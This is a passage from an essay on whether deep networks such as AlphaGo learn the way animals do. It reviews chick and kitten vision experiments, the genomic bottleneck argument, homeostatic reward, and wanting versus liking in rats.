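Designers can also make a network resemble the brain without meaning to. Rats have grid cells in a region next to the hippocampus. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles. Neuroscientists think these cells help the animal keep track of where it is. In 2018, Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out its position from its speed and turns, and some of its units developed grid-like patterns. This looked like a strong example of convergence, because nobody had programmed the grid.

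In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained a large number of such networks with different settings. Many learned to track their position without developing grids. Whether grids appeared depended on particular choices, above all how the modellers encoded position in the answers the networks had to learn. Other reasonable encodings did not produce grids.

Training still produced the grids under some settings, which is useful to know. But modellers who know what they hope to find can keep adjusting a network until it appears, and then their choices partly explain the network's resemblance to the brain. If only a few of the networks that solve a problem resemble the brain, the problem alone doesn't explain the resemblance.

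Bowers and colleagues, also in 2022, argued more broadly that high scores on brain and behaviour benchmarks reveal little about models of vision, because a network may predict responses to a set of photographs for the wrong reasons. If objects of one kind tend to share both a shape and a texture, a network that uses texture can predict the responses of a brain that uses shape. They wanted experiments that change one feature at a time, and said that networks did badly at reproducing many of the effects psychologists had found this way.

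Defenders replied that a deep network is a way of stating a hypothesis, so when one network fails an experiment, researchers can build a better one. They also pointed out that older theories often can't take a photograph as input, and so make no predictions about most of what people see. Both replies are fair defences of the method, but neither justifies inferring from a high score that a network sees the way brains do. The networks that favoured backgrounds over faces are a good example of the problem Bowers and colleagues had in mind.

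### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed from AlphaGo Zero, learned chess from the rules and self-play alone, so it found any chess concept it shares with people for itself. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues searched its network for human chess concepts, such as which side has more valuable pieces and how safe a king is. They used probes, which are small models trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activity.

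Researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activity and follow how they emerged during training. This is better evidence of convergence than a match between the brain's visual areas and convolutional layers, though the game itself may explain the similarity. Losing a queen usually loses the game, so any strong player has to register the loss. Reading a concept from the network's activity also shows only that the information is present. The network may not use it as a person would, as the Go program KataGo's trouble with rings of stones suggests.

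To find concepts that people lacked, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that helped explain its choices but were missing from human games. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another network, then gave four grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in those positions, the grandmasters found its moves more often in new positions.

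The study had only four players, and their improvement might partly reflect practice at this kind of puzzle. If the result holds up, AlphaZero has learned things about chess that people had not found in centuries of play, but people can learn at least some of them from examples. That fits the idea that people and programs discover overlapping parts of what there is to know about a game. The amount of overlap would then depend on the game and on how far each has explored it.

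## How much do differences in sensory input and inborn circuitry matter?

A grandmaster and AlphaZero work from the same chess positions, so their sharing some concepts is not very surprising. But before learning chess, the grandmaster already had a brain wired by evolution and shaped by years of seeing, moving and handling things. AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules. If these differences matter a great deal, we can infer little from the shared chess concepts about how animals learn most of what they know.

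### An exact board and an uncertain world

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so about 572 bits are enough to record where all the stones are. AlphaGo receives this record without error and can take back any move it tries in its exact simulator.

Zador and colleagues point out that an animal acting in the physical world must control its body continuously, with noisy and partial information, real consequences for errors and no option to reset. The information also comes through many senses at once. A human fingertip alone has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. An animal also partly controls its own input, because turning its head changes what it sees. AlphaGo has a little of this control, since the moves it chooses in self-play determine the positions it learns from, but a network that trains on a fixed collection of photographs has none.

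People who object that animals learn from richer input could be making any of three claims.

- Input changes only what a system learns. A Go program learns about Go and a squirrel learns about trees, but they could still use the same learning rule.
- Input changes how much a system has to learn from. Better data, or the freedom to choose one's data, might greatly reduce the number of examples needed.
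- Input changes which mechanisms work. A method that succeeds on an exact board might fail in a body.

Only the claim about mechanisms counts directly against convergence in the learning rule. The way animals control their eyes gives that claim some support. When the head turns, a reflex steadies the gaze within about 10 milliseconds, which is too fast for the cortex to take part. New glasses make the reflex move the eyes by the wrong amount, and the cerebellum recalibrates it over hours or days. A Go program needs no such arrangement, because the board doesn't change while it calculates. Still, an animal could have special circuits for its reflexes and a general learning rule in its cortex, so the reflex shows only that a body needs some things that AlphaGo doesn't.

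### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal has to move itself to learn to see. They raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked while a mechanism carried the other through the same movements, so both had much the same visual experience.

Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had ridden showed no sign of it. In 1970, Hein and colleagues had kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the "walking" eye and failed it with the other, so riding had not simply made them unwilling to move.

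According to Held, an animal learns from the match between its own movements and the changes they cause in its view. If this match is necessary, a network can't learn to see as animals do from photographs or recorded video, however much it trains on.

However, other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues tested kittens that could not walk around. Some watched toy cars race around a track, and others drove a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to judge depth, while kittens that had seen similar light but paid less attention to their surroundings did not. Walk and colleagues concluded that the riders in the carousel had probably paid too little attention. Experiments on human adults have also had mixed results. Held's team found that people wearing prisms, which shift the view sideways, adjusted when they walked but not when someone pushed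 them in a wheelchair, but several other laboratories found that passive movement worked as well as active movement.

Moving probably helps an animal learn to see, partly by giving it a reason to look, but the evidence that movement is necessary is weak. This fits the claim about the amount of data better than the claim about mechanisms.

### Chicks that had seen only one object

With kittens, researchers can only roughly match what two animals see. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has much tighter control because it works with chicks, which can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial networks with 35 chicks from an earlier experiment.

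The researchers hatched the chicks in darkness and moved each into its own chamber, with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint, or become attached to something they see early in life, and stay close to it. In the second week, the familiar object appeared on one screen and a new one on the other, and the chamber recorded where the chick spent its time. The chicks recognised their object from 11 new ranges of viewpoint, even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen before than the unfamiliar object did.

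To train the networks, the researchers rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine and recorded what a virtual animal would see as it moved around. The networks started with random weights and learned from these images without labels. The researchers then froze the weights and trained a simple classifier to use each network's activity to tell the two objects apart, testing it only on views it had not trained on. Convolutional networks with five different learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%; guessing would give 50%.

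Convolutional networks have a design that suits images, so the team also tried one that assumes less. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns for itself which patches to relate to one another. Many researchers think transformers need far more data than brains do. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained them on the principle that views within about 300 milliseconds of each other probably show the same thing. For each view, training reduces this loss:

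loss = −log [ (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / Σ e^(sₖ/τ) ]

- s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the network's response to the view is to its responses to the next two frames.
- The sum in the denominator runs over all the other images in the batch, including those two frames.
- τ is a constant, set to 0.5, that controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose the batch has only two images besides the next two frames, and the view's similarity to each of them is 0.1. If its similarity to each of the next two frames is 0.5, the loss is 0.37. If training raises that similarity to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. The network therefore learns to respond alike to successive views of an object, even when they look quite different, without needing a label for the object.

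The transformers did as well as the chicks or better, though the smallest did worse than the rest. Chicks also seem to learn from how an object's appearance changes over time, since they have trouble recognising it later if it moves too fast or too jerkily during the first week. In the 2024 study, the viewpoints that were easy or hard for the chicks were mostly the same for networks trained in this way, which is better evidence of convergence than similar overall scores.

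The classifier gives the networks some help that the chicks didn't get, since it learns from labelled pictures of both objects. Pandey and colleagues therefore also ran a test without labels. They trained each network to reconstruct pictures of the familiar object and checked whether it reconstructed that object better than the new one. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers did, but the largest transformer showed no reliable difference.

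### Virtual chicks that had to act

A chick also has to use what it sees to decide where to go. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the laboratory put reinforcement-learning programs into virtual bodies and raised them in the virtual chambers. The agents developed a preference for their object, much like imprinting. Almost all the chicks could recognise their object from new viewpoints, but the agents' recognition tended to depend on the view.

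In a harder test, real and virtual chicks saw one object turning in front of one background picture and later had to recognise it against other backgrounds. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) report in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* that the real chicks succeeded after five days of exposure. The virtual chicks trained for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and none succeeded. The simplest of them chose at chance level whenever both objects had the familiar background or both had a new one.

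The agents' reward may explain part of the failure. At each step, it equalled the fraction of the view that the object filled. The object and background always appeared together during training, so an agent could earn the full reward by approaching the whole scene, and nothing encouraged it to separate the two. The chicks had no obvious encouragement either, but they might have used the fact that the object turned while the background stayed still. They may be born with a tendency to treat things that move together as one object, or they may learn it very quickly.

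These results seriously qualify the successes with passive networks. As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, a classifier may find information that a network controlling a body would not use. Chicks and networks therefore converge much more clearly in what they can represent than in how they come to act on it.

Rich input matters for chicks too. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes experiments in which the laboratory raised some chicks with ordinary virtual objects and others with objects that had no surfaces. The chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. For networks, variety of viewpoint seems especially important. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, found that transformers at first sorted objects by colour but came to rely on shape after training on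 the views of a moving animal. Seeing many views of the same object caused the change. An animal gets these views by walking around, which may be one reason moving helped the kittens.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Researchers can't raise a child in a controlled chamber, but they can record part of what a child sees. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a fairly ordinary network on 61 hours of head-camera video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Assuming the child was awake 12 hours a day, that is slightly under 1% of the child's waking life in that period. The network learned to match images with words spoken at about the same time. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

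This is good evidence that a general learning method can pick up the meanings of some everyday words from a child's own experience, without inborn knowledge of language. But the researchers gave the network written transcripts, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. The child had also chosen where to go and what to look at, so the network, like the kitten that rode in the carousel, learned from experience that depended on another learner's choices.

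### How large is the gap in data?

People often say that machines need vastly more data than animals. The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts.

The professional Go player in the LessWrong discussion has 40,000 hours of experience. At an hour per game, that would be 40,000 games, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. If the professional considered one position every second, they would have considered 144 million positions. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, or about 1.2 trillion in total at 150 moves per game.

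A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard 73 million by the age of ten. Meta reported training its 2024 language model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token.

Pandey and colleagues count each tenth of a second of vision as one image, because one theory holds that the brain corrects its predictions about ten times a second. By that count, a newborn animal that sleeps half the time takes in about 3 million images in its first week. The networks had up to 80,000 images, but the transformers in the 2023 study went through theirs 100 times.

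| What is counted | Animal or person | Machine | Machine's total divided by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of Go | 40,000 | 4.9 million | About 120 |
| Go positions considered | 144 million | 1.2 trillion | About 8,000 |
| Words | 73 million | 11 trillion | About 150,000 |
| Different images in the chick's chamber | 3 million | 80,000 | About 0.03 |
| The same images, counting repetition | 3 million | 8 million | About 2.7 |

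All of these comparisons are uneven. AlphaGo Zero ended up far stronger than any professional, so some of its games went toward skill that no person has. But the professional had teachers and could learn from centuries of other people's games, while AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. Llama 3 can write computer programs and state many facts that no ten-year-old knows. The child learned from sights, sounds and touch as well as words. The chick's 3 million images include long runs of nearly identical ones, so the networks' advantage in the fourth row of the table is smaller than it looks.

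But the gap nearly disappears in the comparison where the animal and the network have the same surroundings and much the same task. This suggests that a good part of the usual gap comes from differences in the input and in what each learner already has when we start counting examples. Zador and colleagues write that a child learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, whereas a language model needs practically the whole internet. But by then the child has spent months or years looking at other things, using a brain that evolution had prepared for seeing.

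### Zador's case for inborn wiring

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, had earlier argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that this preparation matters more than any learning rule. He notes that most animals have little time to learn. A squirrel can jump between trees within months of birth, a colt can walk within hours and a spider hatches ready to hunt. A child would have to ask a question every second to get as many labelled examples in a year as some networks need. Many researchers infer that animals have a powerful way of learning without labels, but Zador thinks even this would be too slow for the colt and the spider. He concludes that most animal behaviour is not learned.

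Experiments in which one species raises another's young support him. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by mothers of the other species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Natural selection should also favour such inborn behaviour, because if two species end up equally capable but one is nearly there at birth while the other needs a month of practice, fewer of the first will die young.

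Zador then asks how a genome could hold so much. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming one of 302 neurons takes a little over 8 bits, so a list of where every synapse leads needs only about 58,000 bits, and genes can specify the whole circuit. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each. Naming one of 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, so the full list needs

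10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each with four possible values (2 bits), so it holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits. Specifying every connection in the brain would take roughly 600,000 times as many, even if every gene served that purpose. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Evolution therefore has to compress inborn circuitry into general rules for growing a brain, and these rules give the animal a structure in which it can learn quickly. In rats, for example, the tendency to form a map of a place appears when pups first leave the nest, but they have to learn each map.

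Cannell used much the same arithmetic to argue the opposite, that the brain must learn nearly everything. The arithmetic is consistent with both views because a small genome has room for both compact wiring rules and a general learning rule. One of Zador's examples of a short rule that produces a complex circuit is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, and that rule produces the circuit through learning.

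Zador's argument is very strong for spiders, colts and burrowing mice, but much weaker for Go, which no animal is born able to play. He also accepts that people spend an unusually long time learning. For the human cortex, his argument mainly adds that learning starts from a helpful structure.

In the chick simulations, Pandey and colleagues tested how much such a structure can do without training. They used untrained convolutional networks, so only the classifier had learned anything. A 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer one 76.1%, so design alone took the larger network more than halfway from chance to a perfect score. Training with one common method then added 28.8 points to the small network but only 4.2 to the large one. A four-layer network scored 52.5%, close to chance, before training and 77.2% after training that used time as the learning signal. To some extent, then, inborn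 structure and learning can replace each other, and we can't tell from a good score which of them produced it.

Chicks may also have expectations that experience can't easily remove. *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*, a LessWrong post, discusses a paper by Wood, Ullman and colleagues titled "Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence". Object permanence is the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. A system that learns only from what it sees should give up this belief in a world that contradicts it. If chicks keep it, the same laboratory's network-based account of vision can't be complete.

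Inborn circuitry is also hard to separate from learned circuitry. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina and help shape the visual system. When general-purpose artificial networks train on data with a similar structure, they can develop the local, tiled connections of a convolutional network. The genome might therefore specify a source of practice data and leave some of the wiring to learning.

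### Can pretraining stand in for evolution?

Defenders of deep learning can accept all this and still call the usual comparison unfair. An animal's experience begins after hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a network starts from random weights. Zador himself says that training has to accomplish what evolution, which slowly shapes the species, and learning, which happens faster in each animal, do together. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". On this view, pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from a large and general body of data, corresponds to evolution, and picking up a particular task afterwards from a few examples corresponds to what an animal learns in its lifetime.

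The analogy is useful because in both cases a slow, resource-intensive process makes later learning fast, just as dopamine may slowly train the prefrontal cortex to learn quickly. But the two processes pass on very different amounts of information. A network with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, carries about 1.1 × 10¹² bits into its next task, nearly 200 times what the whole human genome can hold. Zador thinks the genome's limited capacity is an advantage because it favours general rules that work in many situations. As evidence that the limit is not accidental, he notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. This is weak evidence because much of a very large genome is repetitive.

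Pretraining also differs from evolution in what it passes on. A newborn can't inherit knowledge of facts such as the capital of France, but a language model learns them in pretraining, from text by people who had already evolved, grown up and gone to school. The feedback in pretraining is also much more detailed, with a separate correction calculated for every weight. Evolution works with little more than the number of offspring an individual leaves, and it affects synapses only indirectly, through the genome. Pretraining is best seen as a mixture of evolution, childhood and education, and is most like education in what it passes on.

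The reply weakens the complaint that networks need too much data, but it also makes convergence harder to argue for. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, then backpropagation during pretraining does the job of natural selection, and its success is no evidence about how an animal learns during its life. The relevant comparison would be with how a language model learns after pretraining, from examples in its input and without any change to its weights. AlphaGo is an even weaker case for convergence, because its weights stayed fixed when it played Lee Sedol. On this analogy, all of its training corresponds to evolution, and it learned nothing during its lifetime.

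### Has richer input brought machines closer?

Since 2016, engineers have given networks input much more like an animal's. In 2025, Meta researchers trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video. It learned by predicting its own internal representations of missing parts of a video, rather than the pixels. The researchers then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. The system could pick up and put down objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. To choose an action, it predicted the results of several and picked the one whose result was closest to a picture of the goal.

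This system is closer to an animal than AlphaGo is in two ways, because it learned how the world changes without being given the rules and needed little practice with a new body. But it needed about a million hours of video. That is some 45 times the experience of a five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day (about 22,000 hours), and the five-year-old can do far more with its hands. The network also learned from the video passively, since nothing it did could change what the video showed next.

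Robots have made their clearest progress where engineers could make the physical world more like Go. Zador and colleagues (2026) credit reinforcement learning with robots that can walk over natural terrain and drones that race as well as human champions. Such controllers typically practise in a simulator, where a fall does no damage and the program can be restarted any number of times. Kitchens are harder to simulate. Zador and colleagues say that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that the most capable robot in a typical home is still a vacuum cleaner that people regularly have to rescue. They are arguing for more research on brains and bodies, which gives them a reason to stress failures, but they also report the successes.

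Richer input has clearly changed what machines learn, and has let them learn a new body's movements from relatively little practice. It doesn't seem to have forced engineers to give up AlphaGo's learning rule, since V-JEPA 2 and the robots' controllers still learn by backpropagation. Their success counts against the strongest claim about mechanisms, that a system using backpropagation can't learn to control a body at all. It doesn't settle whether such a system could learn as a chick does, from a few days in one body and without a simulator.

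## How much does built-in emotional feedback matter?

In self-play, AlphaGo got feedback only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. An animal gets feedback all day from pain, cold, fear, and pleasant or disgusting tastes, and a social animal also suffers when it is alone. Evolution fixed many of these reactions in advance, and some change with the state of the animal's body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes this change, called alliesthesia. Water is more rewarding when we are thirsty, coolness is more rewarding when we are hot, and even seawater tastes good to an animal short of sodium.

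Built-in emotional signals are called affective feedback. If they only do what a program's reward function does, AlphaGo might learn the way animals do, only with a different goal. If they also change how learning works, AlphaGo's learning is less like an animal's.

### Reward as a return to balance

Most theories of reinforcement learning don't explain where rewards come from, as *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive them from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, water, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits. Each of these has a set point, which is its ideal level. An animal's drive, D, is the distance between its present state and its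 set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which the outcome reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and an animal eats food worth 3 units.

| Energy level before eating | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

AlphaGo's reward for a win is always +1, whereas the value of food to an animal depends on its hunger, so the same food is a reward when the animal is hungry and a punishment when it is full.

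Rats work harder for food the hungrier they are, but a drive equal to the distance makes the food worth 3 at both level 6 and level 2. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the drive rise faster than the distance. In one version that meets their conditions, the drive is the square of the distance, so the food is worth 4² − 1² = 15 at level 6 and 8² − 5² = 39 at level 2. With two needs, the drive in this version is √(a⁴ + b⁴), where a and b are the distances for energy and water. If the animal at level 6 is also 4 units short of water, the food is worth only √(4⁴ + 4⁴) − √(1⁴ + 4⁴) ≈ 6.6 instead of 15. This fits experiments in which one strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying another.

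The theory also gives a reason for γ, the number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an animal is 4 units from its set point and can get back in two steps, passing through a distance of either 1 (the safe route) or 7 (the dangerous one). If the drive is simply the distance, the rewards are 3 and 1 on the safe route and −3 and 7 on the dangerous one. Both add up to 4, so if γ is 1 the animal has no reason to prefer either. If γ is 0.9, the safe route is worth 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 and the dangerous one −3 + 0.9 × 7 = 3.3. Keramati and Gutkin prove that whenever γ is below 1, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

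An animal can't wait for digestion to find out what a meal was worth. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a meal's value from taste and smell. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the brain to overestimate its value.

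Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, looked for such a reward in mice that licked a spout for single drops of water or salt water. When the mice were short of water, their dopamine rose after a drop of water. After a drop of very salty water, it rose briefly and then fell below its normal level. The pattern reversed when the same mice were short of salt, and reversed again when they were once more short of water. A homeostatic model produced errors with the same general pattern. An earlier rat study, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, had suggested that salt might be the only food that can switch between reward and punishment, but the mice's response to water switched in much the same way.

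These results fit the idea that dopamine neurons calculate ordinary prediction errors from a reward that depends on the state of the body. But they leave out much affective feedback. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that help regulate a bodily variable, and that company and novelty have no obvious set point. Animals also sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young, even though dying takes them as far as possible from their set points.

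### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Even if the reward depends on the body, an animal might have to try each outcome in each bodily state to learn its value. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats that had never been short of salt. After a lever came out of the wall with a sound, the researchers squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the other side was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

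After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that create a craving for salt. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their response to the other two levers didn't change. Once their sodium levels returned to normal, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever, also before they had tasted the strong salt water again.

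A learner that stores only values could not have done this. In TD learning, the salt lever would have ended training with a negative value and kept it until the rats had new experiences with the salt. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats had also learned which taste followed the lever, and that when they saw the lever again, they worked out what that taste was worth. All their memories of strong salt were bad, so their brains must also have had some way of valuing salt that didn't come from experience.

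Keramati and Gutkin's theory can supply this if the animal predicts the taste and then calculates how much the salt would reduce its current drive. The animal learns the link between the lever and salt, while the rule that salt is good for a body that lacks it comes from evolution.

AlphaGo can do something similar, because it can apply the rules of Go to any finished game it simulates, even one unlike any in its training. DeepMind's later program MuZero had to learn to predict rewards from those it had already received. A program of that kind, in the rats' place, would have had no past rewards from which to predict that salt would become good. The salt experiment is therefore strong evidence against a pure TD account of motivation, but not against reinforcement learning in general.

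Rats do not always adjust so quickly. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) contrasts the salt result with an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later tested the rats while they were thirsty, with both devices disconnected, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk the sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

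The number of steps between an action and its outcome may explain the difference. In a related experiment, rats had to press a lever and then open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when full but seldom opened the flap. Bodily state apparently directly affected the action closest to the food, while the earlier action kept its old value.

### Wanting and liking

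In a program such as AlphaGo, the reward is one number. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward in animals into three processes that can occur separately: liking, the pleasure of getting something; wanting, the pull towards it; and learning, which includes the associations that predict the reward. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment.) Researchers judge wanting in rats by whether they approach a reward and how hard they work for it, and liking by how they react to a taste. A rat sticks out its tongue or licks its paws at a taste it likes, and gapes at one that disgusts it.

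In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile ones that don't depend on it. In their theory, drugs can make the wanting system overreact, so an addict craves a drug out of proportion to the pleasure it gives. A learner with a single reward signal has no obvious way to get into this state.

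Robinson and Berridge describe wanting with a formula that adds the state of the brain to what the animal has learned:

wanting = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the value learned earlier, and κ is how strongly the present state boosts it. If we leave out the last term, a cue with an r of −2 stays at −2 in the usual state, where κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If κ rises to 20, its logarithm is about 3 and the cue's pull becomes about +1. The formula describes how a repulsive cue can become attractive, but doesn't by itself explain why κ should rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever.

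The salt experiment separates wanting from past learning, but not from liking. More than 80% of the rats also reacted to the lever as if they liked it, and they liked the salt when they tasted it again. The case for separating wanting and liking rests more on experiments that change dopamine. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson concluded, partly from a new study of dopamine-depleted animals, that dopamine makes rewards wanted but produces neither pleasure nor reward learning. Their claim about pleasure fits the recordings of trained monkeys, whose dopamine neurons stopped responding to juice. Their claim about learning is harder to defend because Steinberg and colleagues showed that an artificial burst of dopamine can make a rat learn about a cue it would otherwise ignore.

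Affect includes a signal that trains synapses, a pull towards a cue and a feeling of pleasure. These usually occur together, but an explanation of one may not explain the others. Researchers who want to treat affect as a reward function therefore have to decide which of these parts is the reward.

### Lessons that animals learn easily

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested whether rats can connect any cue with any outcome. The rats drank sweet water from a spout that set off a light and a noise with every lick. The researchers then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, and the rats that had received shocks did the reverse.

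Psychologists call this prepared learning, because animals seem ready to connect some things and not others. This readiness makes sense in nature, where food is a common cause of sickness and sudden pain more often comes from something an animal could have seen or heard.

The result is hard to explain with the Rescorla–Wagner model. In the model's full form, the learning rate is α × β, where α depends only on the cue and β only on the outcome. Suppose a rat learns to associate taste with illness and light with shock at a rate of 0.3, but taste with shock and light with illness at a rate of only 0.01. Multiplying the two fast rates gives α(taste) × β(illness) × α(light) × β(shock) = 0.09. Multiplying the two slow rates gives the product of the same four numbers, but it equals 0.0001. No choice of α and β can satisfy both equations, so the rat must have a separate rate for each pairing of cue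 and outcome.

An adult rat has eaten many meals, so it might have learned earlier in life to associate tastes with feelings in the stomach. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it does show that by adulthood, how quickly a rat learns depends on the kind of unpleasant event as well as how bad it is.

People have similar tendencies. Byrnes retells a story about Dickinson, who ate watermelon one afternoon in Sicily, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon, but felt sick when he got close enough to see it and gagged when he put it in his mouth. He had developed an aversion to watermelon after one illness, even though he had eaten it several hours before he got sick and the wine was the actual cause. He did not yet take this aversion into account when he went looking for the fruit.

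### A general learner with many cost functions

A network could have such a bias without special learning rules. If the signal for illness reached only the circuits that process taste, only those circuits would learn from it. In 2016, Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed a general theory of this kind, in which evolution gave the brain many cost functions (another name for losses). Marblestone returns to the idea in the magazine Asterisk, suggesting that different cost functions may train different parts of the cortex to learn what a species needs.

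AlphaGo Zero used one loss for its whole network. In a brain, one area might learn to predict what the animal will see next while another learns to tell friendly faces from angry ones. Both areas could still use something like backpropagation, which works with any loss that varies smoothly.

Marblestone gives an example, from a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which the genome has to supply only a few simple detectors. An infant can't learn from the label "hand" before it knows any words, but it might be born with a detector for one thing making another move. This detector mostly picks out hands, so it can train the visual system to recognise them. If the infant can also find faces, it can assume that people usually look at what their hands are doing, and so learn to tell where someone is looking. Following people's gaze then helps it learn from adults.

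The model shows that this could work, but not that infants do it. More direct evidence that animals have many teaching signals comes from fruit flies, which have about 20 types of dopamine neuron. Each type signals to its own part of the mushroom body, a centre for learning in the fly's brain. But flies have no cortex, so they are better evidence for the theory's claim about many teaching signals than for its claim about one general learner.

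Engineers' experience suggests, however, that a brain might need few cost functions. Language models acquire a wide range of skills in pretraining by learning to predict the next word, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that simple general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat hand-crafted designs. But language models learn from text in which people have already written about what matters to them. A young animal has only its own experience to learn from, and it can't devote much of it to things that are useless to its species.

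### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In his model, the learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and at first it produces little of use, like a neural network with random weights. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate the body. It is largely hardwired, and it supplies inborn reflexes and the signals that train the learning subsystem.

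This division creates a problem, because people have strong feelings about things they could not have evolved specific reactions to. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but no hardwired brainstem circuit can recognise an admired colleague. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. One might predict goosebumps and another crying, and he thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them. If a situation has often led to a particular inborn reaction, the assessor for that reaction starts to respond to the thought of the situation. The steering subsystem can then react to the assessor's signal without any concept of a colleague.

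Byrnes uses the theory to explain why rats adjust at once to a need for salt but not always to thirst. In his account, the salt lever triggers a bodily prediction of salt, perhaps the one that prepares the mouth to salivate. The steering subsystem evaluates this prediction as bad in a normal rat and good in one that lacks salt. These predictions fade quickly with time and distraction, while a general sense that a plan is good lasts much longer. A rat that has to press a lever, walk to the water and open a flap therefore has no strong bodily prediction at the lever. This also explains the rats' behaviour at the flap and Dickinson's morning search for watermelon. But Byrnes already knew all these results when he worked out the explanation, so they don't test it as a prediction made in advance would.

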